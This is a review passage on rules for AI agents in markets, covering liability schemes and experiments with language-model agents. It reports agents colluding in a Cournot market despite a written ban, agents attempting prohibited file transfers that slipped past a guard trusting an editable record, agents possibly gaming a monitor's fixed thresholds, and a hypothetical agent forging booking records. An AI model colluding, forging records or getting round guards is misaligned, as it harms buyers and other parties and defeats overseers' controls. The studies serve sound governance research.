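*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) uses a story about identical twins to explain what an identity has to track. Anna gets the blame whenever she or her twin, Betty, misbehaves. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty. If each twin is happy as long as one of them succeeds, Anna will willingly confess to Betty's offences, and only punishing both will work. Copies of an agent can relate to each other in either way. A market should treat copies that share a goal as one offender, and copies that have acquired different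 goals as several, but their goals are not visible.

### Identifiers, deposits and liability

The simplest remedy is to register who operates each agent, which Arbel and colleagues call "thin" identity. They illustrate the need for it with an invented case in which a householder accepts an AI system's offer to improve the internet connection, and seventeen copies of the system start working with agents from several other companies. Three months later, federal investigators arrive because the home has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the connection. With a register and reliable logs, investigators could at least find the person or company who ran that agent.

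Identification makes liability possible. If the haulier fines the supermarket 21 for every double booking it detects, ten copies that gain 20 between them will cost the supermarket 21 in fines on average. Copying or renaming agents doesn't help, because the supermarket pays for every detected breach, whichever agent commits it. Törnberg also argues that accountability has to rest on identifiable people or organisations, supported by records of what their agents did and which models they ran on.

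Arbel and colleagues think it is not enough to hold only operators liable. An operator may be bankrupt, abroad or impossible to find, and even a careful one may be unable to predict or supervise what its agent does. They compare this rule to a legal system that holds a shop liable for murders its employee commits, but not the employee, who knows what he plans and can prevent the crime simply by not committing it.

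The comparison seems weaker for ordinary commercial breaches. A supermarket chooses its agent's model and instructions, and repeated fines give it good reason to replace an agent that keeps double-booking. The comparison is more persuasive for a long-running agent that conceals what it is doing.

Deposits help when the operator is out of reach, but they tie up money. A firm with 1,000 agents would have to leave 21,000 idle to cover a rule that an agent gains 2 by breaking, which a large firm can afford more easily than a small one. Whoever sets the deposit also has to anticipate how much an agent could gain from a breach. If an agent finds a breach that gains it 500 and the monitor still catches one breach in ten, only a deposit above 5,000 will deter it.

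The proposal by Arbel and colleagues combines all three remedies in an "algorithmic corporation", owned by identifiable people and run by AI agents. It could hold property and lose it in court, and its contracts would be valid only if they carried its digital certificate. Agents need money and computing power for almost any goal, so those in charge would have reason to share the certificate only with agents that wanted the same things. Corporations that shared it with the wrong agents would lose their assets and disappear. Over time, each surviving corporation would pursue fairly consistent goals and respond to penalties as a single agent. Courts could then hold agents with shared goals responsible without examining their internal workings.

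Nobody has tested this prediction about incentives on real companies. It also depends on the corporation having enough to lose. A corporation with assets of 12 would gain from the breach in the earlier example, so the law would probably have to require a minimum amount of capital, which would work much like a deposit.

### The power of whoever runs the register

All these remedies give somebody the power to decide who may trade. The keeper of a register can delay a rival's application or remove the rival from the register, and the holder of the deposits can seize them on a false charge. Liability depends on an official record of who owns each agent, so anyone who can alter that record can shift the blame. The technical schemes mostly assume this problem doesn't arise. Zhu and Wang's guarantees fail if somebody corrupts the ledger, and Pitt and colleagues treated the head of their institution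 as fixed.

One reply is that similar powers already exist. States keep company registers, and banks must identify their customers, a duty that Arbel and colleagues use as a model for thin identity. Registering operators instead of every copy of every agent would add relatively little, and courts already hear complaints about such decisions. But Arbel and colleagues would also use access to American markets and computing power to keep algorithmic corporations from fleeing to lax jurisdictions. An excluded firm would then lose much more than its place in one market.

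Another reply is to divide the work among separate bodies. One could issue identifiers, another could hold deposits and a third could judge breaches, so that a corrupt registrar could not also take an agent's money. The recorded reasons and independent appeals that Törnberg proposed for journals could apply here too. He would also make authority depend on an official's performance. He warns that appeals can repeat the original bias unless they are truly independent, and that promoting people for past performance can concentrate power among those who already have it.

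If registers competed, an honest firm could leave an abusive register, but a dishonest firm could also leave a strict one. To stop dishonest firms from doing this, the registers would have to honour one another's bans, and a false entry in one register would then exclude a firm from all of them.

A program on a public blockchain could hold the deposits, so no company could seize them at will. This works for breaches the program can verify, such as a missed payment. If tins arrive dented, somebody has to report the damage to the program, and that person decides who loses the deposit.

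## Experiments on rules for language-model agents

Language models can read a rule and look for a way around it, which the agents in Pitt and colleagues' simulated institutions could not do because they followed set tendencies. In 2026, several research groups tested premise 3 by putting language-model agents into small games and changing the rules.

### Cooperation with and without a mechanism

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave language models four social dilemmas and told each model to maximise its own points. One was the prisoner's dilemma. In the others, agents decided whether to pay into a common pot, whether to trust a partner with an investment, and how far to undercut a rival's price. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, the older GPT-4o and a small Qwen model.

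When the agents played once with no further rules, the recent models nearly always defected. GPT-4o still cooperated about half the time in three of the four games. The models not trained to reason step by step also defected in these games, although earlier research had found such models more cooperative than reasoning models.

Tewolde and colleagues then added one of four mechanisms:

- Repetition keeps the same agents together. After each round there is an 80% chance of another, and each agent can see what happened in the previous three.
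- Reputation gives an agent a new partner every round and shows it what that partner did recently. A fuller version adds the records of the partner's earlier partners.
- A mediator chooses for any agent that delegates to it, following a plan that everyone can see. In the lorry game from the first section, it could cooperate for two agents that both delegate and defect for one that delegates alone. If the other agent delegates, an agent then gets 3 by delegating too and at most 1 by staying out.
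- A contract sets payments between the agents that depend on what they do. In the lorry game, a payment for double booking would work like the haulier's charge, except that the money would go to the other agent.

The agents wrote the mediators' plans and the contracts themselves. Each proposed one, and they voted on which to use.

The table gives the average payoff on a scale where 0 is what the agents earn if all defect and 1 is what they earn if all cooperate. The last column shows the result after a simulation in which users gradually switched to the models that earned more.

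| Mechanism | All models equally common | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, fuller records | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Switching drove out the more cooperative models when there was no mechanism, but with one, it mostly drove out models that used the mechanism badly, such as GPT-4o, which often failed to delegate to a mediator even when delegating was in its interest. The result with a mechanism is encouraging for premise 5, because competition strengthened cooperation. But users could switch only among the models in the study, so nobody could introduce a new agent built to exploit the others.

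The agents mostly cited their own gain to justify their choices, so the cooperation did not depend on ethics. Tewolde and colleagues proved that all four mechanisms can sustain full cooperation among self-interested agents. But universal defection remains an equilibrium, and the theory does not determine which equilibrium a group will reach.

Reputation did worst, which is a problem for markets where strangers meet only once. The agents often cited uncertainty about their partners' intentions, and they cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record. Reputation did even worse when records were fuller or further rounds were more likely, although in theory a higher chance of further rounds should help, as it did for tit-for-tat. The records in these experiments were accurate, whereas posting a false review on ERC-8004 cost a few cents at most.

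Contracts raised total payoffs but divided them unevenly. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than full cooperation would have given it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56, partly because it was sometimes too generous.

In the experiment, enforcement was free and perfect. Payments happened automatically, and a mediator could not depart from its plan. The experiment therefore shows that current models will often use a working institution, but someone still has to build one.

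### The governance graph

Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, propose a way to build the enforcement. Their governance graph is a public map of the standings an agent can have and the permitted moves between them. The haulier in the lorry example could use one with four states:

1. **Active.** The agent can book lorries as normal.
2. **Warning.** The agent can still book, but the haulier checks its orders more closely.
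3. **Fined.** The agent pays a charge on its bookings.
4. **Suspended.** The agent cannot book at all for a set time.

Each move between states has a trigger, such as a second double booking, and a waiting period before the same move can happen again. Some moves lead back to Active, so an agent that behaves well can recover its standing.

A public document called the manifest sets out the rules in a version of Crawford and Ostrom's grammar. A monitoring program, the Oracle, checks public records against the manifest, and a second program, the Controller, carries out the penalties. In the group's working version, the Controller can make only the moves the manifest lists. This limits the power of whoever runs the system but leaves a great deal of power with whoever writes the manifest.

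The simplest graph has two states, Active and Suspended, and about three settings to choose, but it treats a small pricing error the same as a cartel. The four-state version can respond in proportion to the violation, but it has at least 18 settings, which makes it harder to check and adjust. Pierucci and colleagues think no single design suits every case.

They rely on formal sanctions alone. Humans often follow norms out of conscience, shame or concern for their reputation, and AI systems may have no reliable equivalent. Their approach uses premise 3 without premise 4, which makes it a useful test of how much rules can achieve on their own.

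### A written ban and an enforced one

The same group ran that test in a companion paper with the same main title, *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026). They used a Cournot market, a standard economic model in which firms choose how much to produce and prices fall as total output rises. Two agents each ran a firm that could make two products. They could not exchange messages, but they saw the results of up to 30 past rounds and kept notes.

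The agents can collude by each leaving one product to the other. Lin and colleagues found this in 2024, in the experiment that the group was replicating, and their figures show why it is profitable. Suppose each firm makes one product for 40 a unit and the other for 50, and its rival's costs are reversed. The price of each product is 100 minus half its total output.

At the Nash equilibrium of a single round, each firm makes about 47 units of the product it can make more cheaply and 27 of the other. Both prices are about 63, and each firm earns about 1,444. If each firm makes only its cheaper product, it produces 60 units and earns 1,800, and both prices rise to 70. Buyers pay more per unit and get 60 units of each product instead of 73.

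The researchers compared three regimes. In the first, the agents only had to maximise profit. In the second, they also received a written constitution that prohibited coordinating output, dividing the products among themselves and restricting supply to raise prices. In the third, they had no constitution but were subject to a governance graph.

The graph's Oracle applied fixed numerical thresholds to the public results. It looked for firms that changed output together, output levels that stayed unusually similar, and signs that the firms had split the products between them. The Controller began with a warning. It could then fine a firm 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200, and finally suspend it. Two clean rounds earned a credit that reduced the fine. Both firms saw a notice of their standing every round.

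By Lin's figures, a firm gains about 356 a round by dividing the market, and a 35% fine on a profit of 1,800 costs it 630. Dividing the market stops paying if the firm is fined more than 56% of the time. If the fine is 100% of profit, being fined 20% of the time is enough.

The agents ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in matched and mixed pairs, with 90 runs under each regime. The collusion score ranges from 0 to 4 and measures how far the firms specialised and dominated single products, compared with the Nash equilibrium.

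| | No governance | Written constitution | Enforced graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |

The graph lowered the average score for all six pairings. The constitution reduced the score from 3.20 to 2.40 when both firms ran on Grok-4 Fast, but raised it from 2.93 to 3.60 when both ran on GPT-5 Mini.

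The threat of penalties alone did not stop the agents from breaking the rules. The Controller acted in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. Nearly a quarter of the runs still ended in strong or severe collusion.

The experiment has three weaknesses. The score uses much the same signals that the Oracle punished, so firms could have lowered it without becoming much more competitive. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might learn to game fixed thresholds. The notices also advised firms to diversify, and no regime had notices without fines, so the effect of the fines is hard to separate from the effect of the advice. Finally, the researchers tuned the sanctions in trial runs before the main comparison but used one fixed text for the constitution.

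They conclude that written prohibitions do not reliably constrain agents under pressure to optimise. That may be true of this constitution, which also included an instruction for each firm to maximise its own profit. Another experiment had a very different result.

### A written rule that worked and a guard that failed

*Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) reported the first results of POLIS, a research programme on institutions for AI agents. In its main experiment, a planning agent handled a confidential file belonging to an organisation called Alpha. The agent could give the job to a specialist at Alpha or at another organisation, Beta. The file could go to Beta only with approval or after authorised removal of the sensitive content.

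Sending the file to Beta was worth 10 points, or 9 if the agent asked for approval first. As the value of keeping the job inside Alpha fell from 10 points to 2, the violation rate of agents without rules rose from 0% to 20.8%.

The experiment compared six arrangements, with 384 episodes of each, on four models: Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Mistral Small 4, GPT-4.1 Mini and DeepSeek V3.2. A guard here is a program that checks each action and can block it.

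| Arrangement | Episodes with a violation | Jobs completed within the rules |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 46 | 332 |
| Short written rule | 27 | 349 |
| Detailed written rule | 0 | 365 |
| Detailed written rule plus the original permission | 7 | 359 |
| Guard that trusted an editable record | 22 | 358 |
| Guard that checked the original authority | 0 | 367 |

The guard that failed had worked as designed, but it checked a record of permissions that could change while the agent was handling the file, even when nobody with authority had relaxed the restriction. All 22 violations came from the 96 episodes that Abdullah X had set up so that the record could come to differ from the original permission.

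DeepSeek V3.2 was responsible for 18 of them, and two of the other models for none. In a smaller test on difficult cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 committed violations in 25% of episodes with this guard. A marketplace operator who tested such a guard only on models that rarely commit violations might wrongly conclude that it was safe.

Two of the arrangements had no violations. Under the detailed written rule, the agent never attempted a prohibited action. Under the guard that checked the original authority, the agent attempted a prohibited action in 51 episodes, and the guard blocked every attempt. In 44 of those episodes, the agent then finished the job safely by another route.

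In a less controlled setting, those 51 attempts could become violations if the agent found a route that the guard did not cover. With only the written rule, nothing would stop a different model that ignored it. Using both the guard and the written rule seems sensible, but none of the six arrangements combined them. Zero violations in 384 episodes is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%.

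The results do not establish whether written rules or guards are better, because the agents had different information. Agents given the detailed rule were told that ordinary changes to a file do not lift its restriction, while agents with guards knew what their guard checked.

The written rule may have done better here than in the Cournot market because it was easier to obey. It prohibited a specific act, and an agent that asked for approval lost only one point in ten. A firm in the market had to recognise a pattern that developed over many rounds, and to compete, it had to give up about a fifth of the profit it could make by colluding. The studies also used different models, so this explanation is tentative.

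Only one planning agent made decisions in the POLIS experiment. The specialists were part of the program, and a job ended once the agent had successfully delegated it. The experiment therefore tests whether an agent respects a boundary between two principals, but not how several agents with conflicting aims would treat one another.

A smaller POLIS experiment did use four separate agents, which shared 100 units of computing capacity. No agent could receive more than 30 units. Some agents could see this limit and others could not. Among self-interested agents that needed less than 30, showing the limit raised the number that asked for exactly 30 from 0 to 7 out of 256. Among agents that had to maximise everyone's welfare, the number rose from 2 to 16. Adding an instruction to request only what the task needed reduced both numbers to zero. The effects are small, but they show that publishing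 a rule can change behaviour even when its enforcement stays the same.

### Who bears the loss

In *Institutional Red-Teaming*, Chen (2026) found a much larger effect of this kind. The method is to keep the agents, their goals and the task fixed, change one rule and see whether harmful behaviour appears. Chen applied it to rules about who bears the loss when a group fails. In practice, bearing the loss could mean that an agent is shut down or has its budget cut.

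Each game had three agents with 12 units of resources between them. They had three rounds to contribute a required amount, the threshold, to a common fund. Everyone still in the game survived if they reached it, and everyone lost if they were still short after the last round. If they fell short in an earlier round, one of five rules applied: the group lost nobody, a random agent, an agent chosen by vote, the poorest agent or the richest agent.

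Suppose three agents have 1, 5 and 6 units, and all survive if their contributions to a shared fund reach 10. They can do this by contributing 1, 4 and 5, which leaves them 2 units in total. If the fund falls short, the poorest agent loses. If the agent with 5 contributes everything and the others contribute nothing, the fund falls short and that agent becomes the poorest. Contributing nothing is safer for the agents with 5 and 6, because if both do so, the agent with 1 will be the poorest whatever it does.

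If everyone contributes nothing, the group therefore loses the agent with 1 unit, even though the other two had enough to save all three. The survivors gain nothing, because they must still contribute 10 units from the 11 they hold between them, which leaves them with 1 unit instead of 2.

The other rules create different problems in the same game:

- If nobody loses until the end, waiting seems free, and the group may wait too long.
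- If a random agent loses, paying in gives an agent no personal protection. After a round in which nobody pays, two of the three possible draws leave the group with only 6 or 7 units, which is not enough to reach 10.
- If the agents vote, they have reason to save their resources for bargaining. Voting out either of the richer agents would make the threshold unreachable.
- If the richest agent loses, the agent with 6 can pay in 2 and pass the danger to the agent with 5. If the group then loses that agent, the other two need 8 more units and have only 5.

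Chen ran 33,924 games across 228 combinations of resources and threshold. Each of the seven populations ran on a single model. The table shows the average percentage of agents eliminated.

| Population | All at the end | Random agent | Agent chosen by vote | Poorest agent | Richest agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemini-3-pro | 41 | 16 | 18 | 48 | 9 |
| gpt-5.1 | 23 | 40 | 76 | 71 | 37 |
| gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 0 | 15 | 32 | 34 | 30 |
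| gpt-4.1-mini | 0 | 13 | 13 | 16 | 29 |
| gpt-4.1-nano | 0 | 9 | 8 | 15 | 22 |
| claude-3.5-haiku | 0 | 18 | 35 | 19 | 42 |
| claude-haiku-4.5 | 0 | 21 | 47 | 46 | 58 |

Changing only the rule moved the average by 22 to 58 percentage points, depending on the population. No rule was safest in every population, because each rule removes one reason to hold back and introduces another, and models differ in which reasons they act on. For example, the rule against the richest agent gives that agent a reason to fill the fund early. This rule worked well with gemini-3-pro but was the worst of the five with claude-haiku-4.5.

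A designer who had tested only the last five populations in the table would have chosen the rule that lets everyone lose at the end. With gemini-3-pro, that rule eliminated 41% of the agents. Most of the failures came at intermediate thresholds, and the group did better again when the threshold required everything it had.

Making the poorest agent lose was never clearly the safest rule for any population in any of the 228 combinations. Under this rule, an agent with the fewest resources was eliminated in 30% to 87% of games.

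Chen then tested the rule's wording on gpt-5.1 in single-round games. When the rule stated that the poorest agent would lose, a poorest agent was eliminated in 81% of games. When Chen deleted that statement without changing the mechanics, the rate fell to 22% and average payments rose from 29% of the threshold to 129%.

Chen attributes this to naming a target, not to the payoffs, which were identical. But deleting the statement also removed information. A richer agent that knows the poorest will lose can safely pay nothing, while one that doesn't know who will lose has reason to help. In three-round games, Chen also tried less dramatic wording that kept the information, and the figure barely changed, from 87% to 84%. So the agents' knowledge seems to matter more than how dramatic the rule's wording is.

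Keeping the rule secret is a weak remedy. In three-round games where the rule did not name the target, a poorest agent was still eliminated 65% of the time. After the first elimination, the agents inferred the hidden rule in about two thirds of their recorded reasoning. Hiding the rule would also conflict with the public manifest of a governance graph, which is supposed to let agents see the penalties in advance.

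### From small games to open populations

These experiments had between one and four decision-makers and a fixed list of moves. The decision-makers could not leave and return under a new name, copy an agent, bribe the monitor or run out of money to pay a fine. Enforcement worked as intended, except for the deliberately flawed POLIS guard. Rules should work best under these conditions, so the successes may not carry over to an open market.

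The failures seem more informative. If three agents that can see one another's resources let the poorest one lose for no gain, we have little reason to trust the same rule among thousands of strangers. But a game can exaggerate a problem. Chen's agents were told to survive and become the richest. When Chen gave them a cooperative goal instead, the elimination rate for the poorest agents in three-round games fell from 87% to 68%. A company's agent would normally also have broader instructions and a reputation to protect.

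Newer models could also behave differently. In Anthropic's programming experiment, they were much better than older ones at reaching a truce. But a more capable agent might be better at finding a gap in a guard. Chen recommends testing a rule on the agents that will be subject to it, and retesting it after any change to the models, their resources or the rule's wording.

Automatic search may be able to find good rules, though the results so far depend on the setting. In *Internal vs. External*, Niranjani, Kumar and Phan Xuan compared rules that agents agreed on by discussion with rules found by an evolutionary search. Across 180 runs, the evolved rules did better where the agents had to act together for a common benefit. Neither kind improved trading between pairs of agents, which is closer to what the cannery and the supermarket do.

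Researchers are also building less restricted environments. *House Rules* introduces one that combines a market for computer code, a poker tournament and a public chat channel. Users can vary how agents score points, whether buyers can review trades, who pays for purchases and which identities are visible. This would let researchers study several rules at once, as agents in a real market would encounter them.

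Choosing a rule is harder in an open market, because the operator doesn't know which models will join. The operator could admit only models it has tested, but that would make the market less open. Or it could choose the rule with the best worst case, which in Chen's results is random loss. That rule eliminated 40% of agents in its worst population, compared with 41% when everyone loses at the end. The operator would avoid the 76% elimination rate that voting produced with gpt-5.1, but would give up the near-perfect record that the all-or-nothing rule had with five of the seven populations. Chen did not test populations of mixed models, which an open market would have.

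## Machine ethics in a mixed population

The operator of an open market for AI agents can test its rules on particular models, but has little control over what the agents that join will consider acceptable. Premise 4 is that the agents' own ethics restrain them in situations the rules don't cover. In a mixed population, one agent's restraint also has to fit with what the others think is right.

### Kinds of ethical agent

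In 2006, the philosopher James Moor distinguished several kinds of ethical agent. An implicit ethical agent behaves acceptably because its designers built in the right behaviour. A cash machine that always pays out the correct amount is an example, although nothing in its software represents honesty. An explicit ethical agent represents ethical considerations and uses them to choose between actions. A full ethical agent can also justify its judgements, and has the consciousness, intentions and free will we normally attribute to a responsible adult.

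Cognizant's purchasing system was implicitly ethical because ordinary code kept the buyer's agent within its price limit. A language model behaves like an explicit ethical agent when it declines to mislead a supplier and explains why. Philosophers disagree about whether a machine could ever be a full ethical agent, but premise 4 doesn't depend on the answer because it concerns what agents do.

In their book *Moral Machines* (2009), Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen described two ways of building ethical agents. A top-down designer starts from an ethical theory or a list of principles and turns it into a procedure. But principles conflict, and no program can calculate all the consequences of an action. A bottom-up designer lets the agent learn from examples and feedback. The agent may then cope with cases that nobody anticipated, but the designer can't be sure what it has learned. Wallach and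 Allen expected practical systems to need both approaches. In *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi lean towards learning because they think defining constraints from any single type of morality is extremely hard and can be risky.

Current language models get their dispositions in both ways. They first learn to predict a huge amount of human writing, which contains many moral views. Developers then train them on examples of good answers and on ratings from people or other models. Some developers also write down principles. In constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises and revises its own answers in light of such principles and then trains on the results. A principal's instructions can also push an agent towards ruthlessness or generosity, so two agents in the same market can differ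 in their ethics even if they run on the same model.

### Three well-behaved agents and twelve lorries

Suppose a haulier has 12 lorries free next week, and three supermarkets, North, East and West, have asked for 18 in total. The haulier lets the supermarkets' agents decide how to divide the lorries, but will sell the space elsewhere unless all three agree by six o'clock. West's shelves are nearly empty, so its shoppers would benefit most from a delivery.

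| | Lorries requested | Place in the booking order | Benefit to shoppers per lorry |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 8 | First | 2 |
| East | 4 | Second | 3 |
| West | 6 | Third | 5 |

North's agent is a consequentialist, meaning it judges an action by its results. It proposes 2 lorries for North, 4 for East and 6 for West, for a total benefit of 46. West's agent honours bookings in the order they arrived, which gives North 8, East 4 and West none, for a total benefit of 28. East's agent proposes equal shares of 4 each, for a total benefit of 40.

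None of these agents is selfish. North's agent would give up three quarters of what North asked for, West's agent would leave West with nothing, and East gets 4 lorries under every plan, but they still can't agree. As the deadline approaches, North's agent gives way, because a benefit of 28 is better than none. West's agent refuses to depart from the booking order. East's agent judges plans only by equality, and no lorries for any of the three supermarkets is more equal than a division of 8, 4 and 0, so it refuses too. The haulier sells the space to somebody else.

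A more sensible version of East's agent would also care about waste and eventually compromise. West's agent would then get its way because it is the least flexible, and its plan benefits shoppers the least of the three. North's agent could prevent this by forging the booking records so that West appears first and East second. West's agent would then insist on 6 lorries for West, 4 for East and 2 for North, which is what North's agent wanted. A strict consequentialist might think the forgery justified, but West's agent would consider it a serious wrong.

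### A common minimum or ethics by agreement

One response is to require every agent to meet a common minimum, such as keeping agreements and not deceiving others or sabotaging their work. This would rule out the forged records, and agents with very different ethics could accept it. But all three original proposals already met this minimum, so it would not have saved the delivery. The operator could add a rule for dividing lorries, but any such rule would favour one agent's ethics over the others', and the operator would have to justify the choice.

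The other response is to let the agents agree on their ethics. The philosopher David Gauthier argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that rational parties would accept limits on their own conduct if each did better than it would with no agreement. The three agents could follow the booking order one week, maximise the total benefit the next and divide the lorries equally in the third. If the figures stayed the same, shoppers would get an average benefit of 38 a week instead of nothing. However, a party's gains from bargaining depend on what it can withhold. A corner shop with no agent would have no say, and the supermarkets could agree to take its lorries.

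### Learners with different moral rewards

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, simulated agents with different ethics learning from one another's behaviour. Sixteen agents repeatedly played a prisoner's dilemma. Each player earned 3 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 4 and the cooperator 0. In each of 30,000 episodes, every agent looked at the others' latest moves, chose a partner and played.

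The agents used reinforcement learning, which means they learned by trial and error to get more reward, and the researchers gave them different rewards:

- A selfish agent's reward was its own payoff.
- A utilitarian agent's reward was the sum of both payoffs.
- A rule-follower lost reward if it defected against a partner that had just cooperated.
- An equality-minded agent got more reward the closer the two payoffs were.
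- A kind agent got a reward for cooperating with anyone.

There were also four antisocial types with the opposite rewards. Each population had eight agents of one type and one of each other type.

By the end, cooperation reached about 70% in the populations with a utilitarian or kind majority, but only about 60% in the population with a rule-following majority. The rule-followers had learned to cooperate almost all the time, but they mostly chose antisocial partners. Their rule penalised them only for defecting against a cooperator, so the safest way to obey it was to choose defectors as partners. The defectors exploited them, and the rule-followers earned less than any other type.

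The equality-minded agents never learned to cooperate fully, because mutual defection is as equal as mutual cooperation. East's agent had the same weakness. Yet selfish agents cooperated most, close to 40% of the time, when equality-minded agents were in the majority. When the majority were utilitarians, the best-behaved group, the selfish agents' cooperation eventually fell to about 10%.

These learners were small networks choosing between two moves, so the percentages don't apply to language models. But the rule-followers' mistake could also happen in a market. An agent that must never break a promise can comply by never making one, or by dealing only with partners so unreliable that it owes them nothing.

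### Asking what would happen if everyone did this

Moral philosophers have long tested an action by asking what would happen if everybody did the same. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) applies this test to language models in a simulation called GovSim. In one version, five agents fish a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month they choose their catches privately, see what everyone took and then talk. The remaining fish double, up to the lake's limit. If each agent takes 10 tons, 50 remain and the lake refills. If each takes 12, the stock recovers to only 80 tons after the first month and 40 after the second, and the agents empty the lake in the third.

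GPT-4o did best of the fifteen models that the researchers tested in 2024. It preserved the resource for a full year in 53% of runs across the lake and two similar settings, while most of the other models never did. When a newcomer instructed to maximise its own profit joined four established GPT-4o agents, the figure fell to 33%.

The researchers then reminded each agent that stocks would fall if everyone took more than a stated amount, and the resource lasted four months longer on average. The reminder may have helped more by telling the agents the sustainable limit than by prompting moral reasoning. Models that were better at calculating this limit in separate tests had also preserved the resource for longer.

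*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) supports this doubt. It repeated the lake experiment with three runs per set-up. The reminder extended survival from one month to twelve for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4-turbo and DeepSeek-V3 already lasted twelve months without it, and two Llama 2 models failed in the first month either way. GPT-4o preserved the lake with or without the reminder, but its agents' average catch rose from about 6 tons a month to nearly 10 with it. That increase is easier to explain if the agents learned the catch limit from the reminder than if they took it as a moral appeal for restraint.

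Curvo and colleagues also mixed models. A single GPT-4o-mini agent took too much in the first month, before the agents could talk, and reduced its catch after others objected. When the other four agents were DeepSeek-V3, the lake survived every run. With three DeepSeek-V3 agents and two GPT-4o-mini agents, it survived one run in three, and with two DeepSeek-V3 agents and three GPT-4o-mini agents, it collapsed in the first month. The lake also collapsed with four GPT-4-turbo agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent, although all-GPT-4-turbo groups had managed it perfectly.

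Small changes in presentation also affect how models behave. When the researchers replaced the lake with a mathematically equivalent scenario, a house where rubbish accumulated, most of the models that had emptied the lake kept the house habitable for a year.

A later version of the game, in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), let agents running on eight newer models write their own laws as short programs and vote on them. Each agent needed 7 units of fish a round and starved if its catch and savings fell short. When fish were plentiful, 75% of communities with lawmaking survived without starvation, compared with 52.5% of those without it, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. When the sustainable catch fell to 28 units, enough to feed four of the five agents, 2.5% of communities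 with lawmaking survived without starvation, and none did without it.

Agents in the struggling communities often proposed removing a member and then voted the proposal down. Rehm tested one such law on many voters. They approved it 8% of the time when the preview named the agent it would remove, and 55% when the removal would come later. In another test, one sentence of framing raised the share of agents that would vote for their own removal from 2.5% to 91%. The agents expressed ethical concern throughout, so an agent's stated ethics may be a poor guide to its vote. Whoever designs the ballot could influence the result more than the voters' values do.

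A shared reserve of 100 units helped more than any of this framing, raising survival without starvation from 2.5% to 27.5%. Ten of the eleven successful communities kept all five members.

### Reasoning models and the temptation to free-ride

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that better reasoning made agents less cooperative in several models. Seven agents each received 20 tokens a round and could keep them or pay them into a common pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally. With all seven sharing one pot, each token paid in returned 1.6 tokens to the group but only 0.23 to the agent that paid. Each round, agents could also choose to join a group whose members could reward or punish one another. The instructions did not tell them what to aim for.

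The table covers some of the models. A free-rider is an agent that contributed 5 tokens or fewer.

| Model | Type | Average contribution | Free-riders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Traditional | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | Traditional | 13.7 | 0% |
| o1-mini | Reasoning | 5.4 | 69% |
| o1-preview | Reasoning | 9.2 | 51% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | Reasoning | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | Reasoning | 12.6 | 30% |

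o3-mini at medium effort was an exception to this pattern, with no free-riders. At high effort, it earned about 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 it would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished. Punishment is the likely reason, because each unit of punishment took 1 token from the punisher and 3 from the target.

These models are old by 2026 standards. When Tewolde and colleagues told newer models to maximise their own points, those that did not reason step by step also defected. An agent's goal may therefore matter as much as how carefully it reasons.

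*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) scored agents from 0 to 1 on how morally they acted against different opponents. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored higher than DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. Both behaved steadily in a public goods game but more variably in the prisoner's dilemma, while DeepSeek-R1 did the reverse. An operator who tested agents in only one of these games could easily misjudge how reliable they were.

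### One cooperative agent among untrained ones

A market operator can't retrain every agent that arrives, but a few cooperative agents might influence the rest. Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *You Only Align Once*, using a game where teams of five discuss and vote on whether to cooperate with another team. They trained a small model, Qwen3-14B, on persuasive cooperative arguments from a larger model. A team of untrained Qwen3-14B agents cooperated in 24.8% of rounds. Replacing one of them with a trained agent raised this to 62.2%, and a team of five trained agents reached 95.6%.

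Much of the effect came from the trained agent's arguments. When the agent could announce its vote but not explain it, the team cooperated in only 38% of rounds. Some of the agent's influence remained after it was removed. In teams that had settled into cooperation, replacing it with an untrained agent lowered the cooperation rate from 92.6% to 64.3%. The remaining members could still see the previous round's result, which may have encouraged them to keep cooperating.

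Some of the improvement was unrelated to ethics, because an agent trained on general reasoning also raised cooperation, to 41%. Influence was also much weaker when agents met in pairs, as the cannery and the supermarkets would in most of their dealings. In a simulation of 100 agents trading food, untrained agents completed about 35% of trades with one another when no agents were trained and only 38% when half were.

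The same method can spread bad behaviour. One agent trained to argue for defection cut cooperation from 62% to 13% in a team running on Llama 3.1 8B. For the cooperative version, Hsing and colleagues selected examples in which the agent cooperated whatever the other side did and left out any that reasoned in terms of retaliation. Such agents could let defectors spread, like the unconditional cooperators in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

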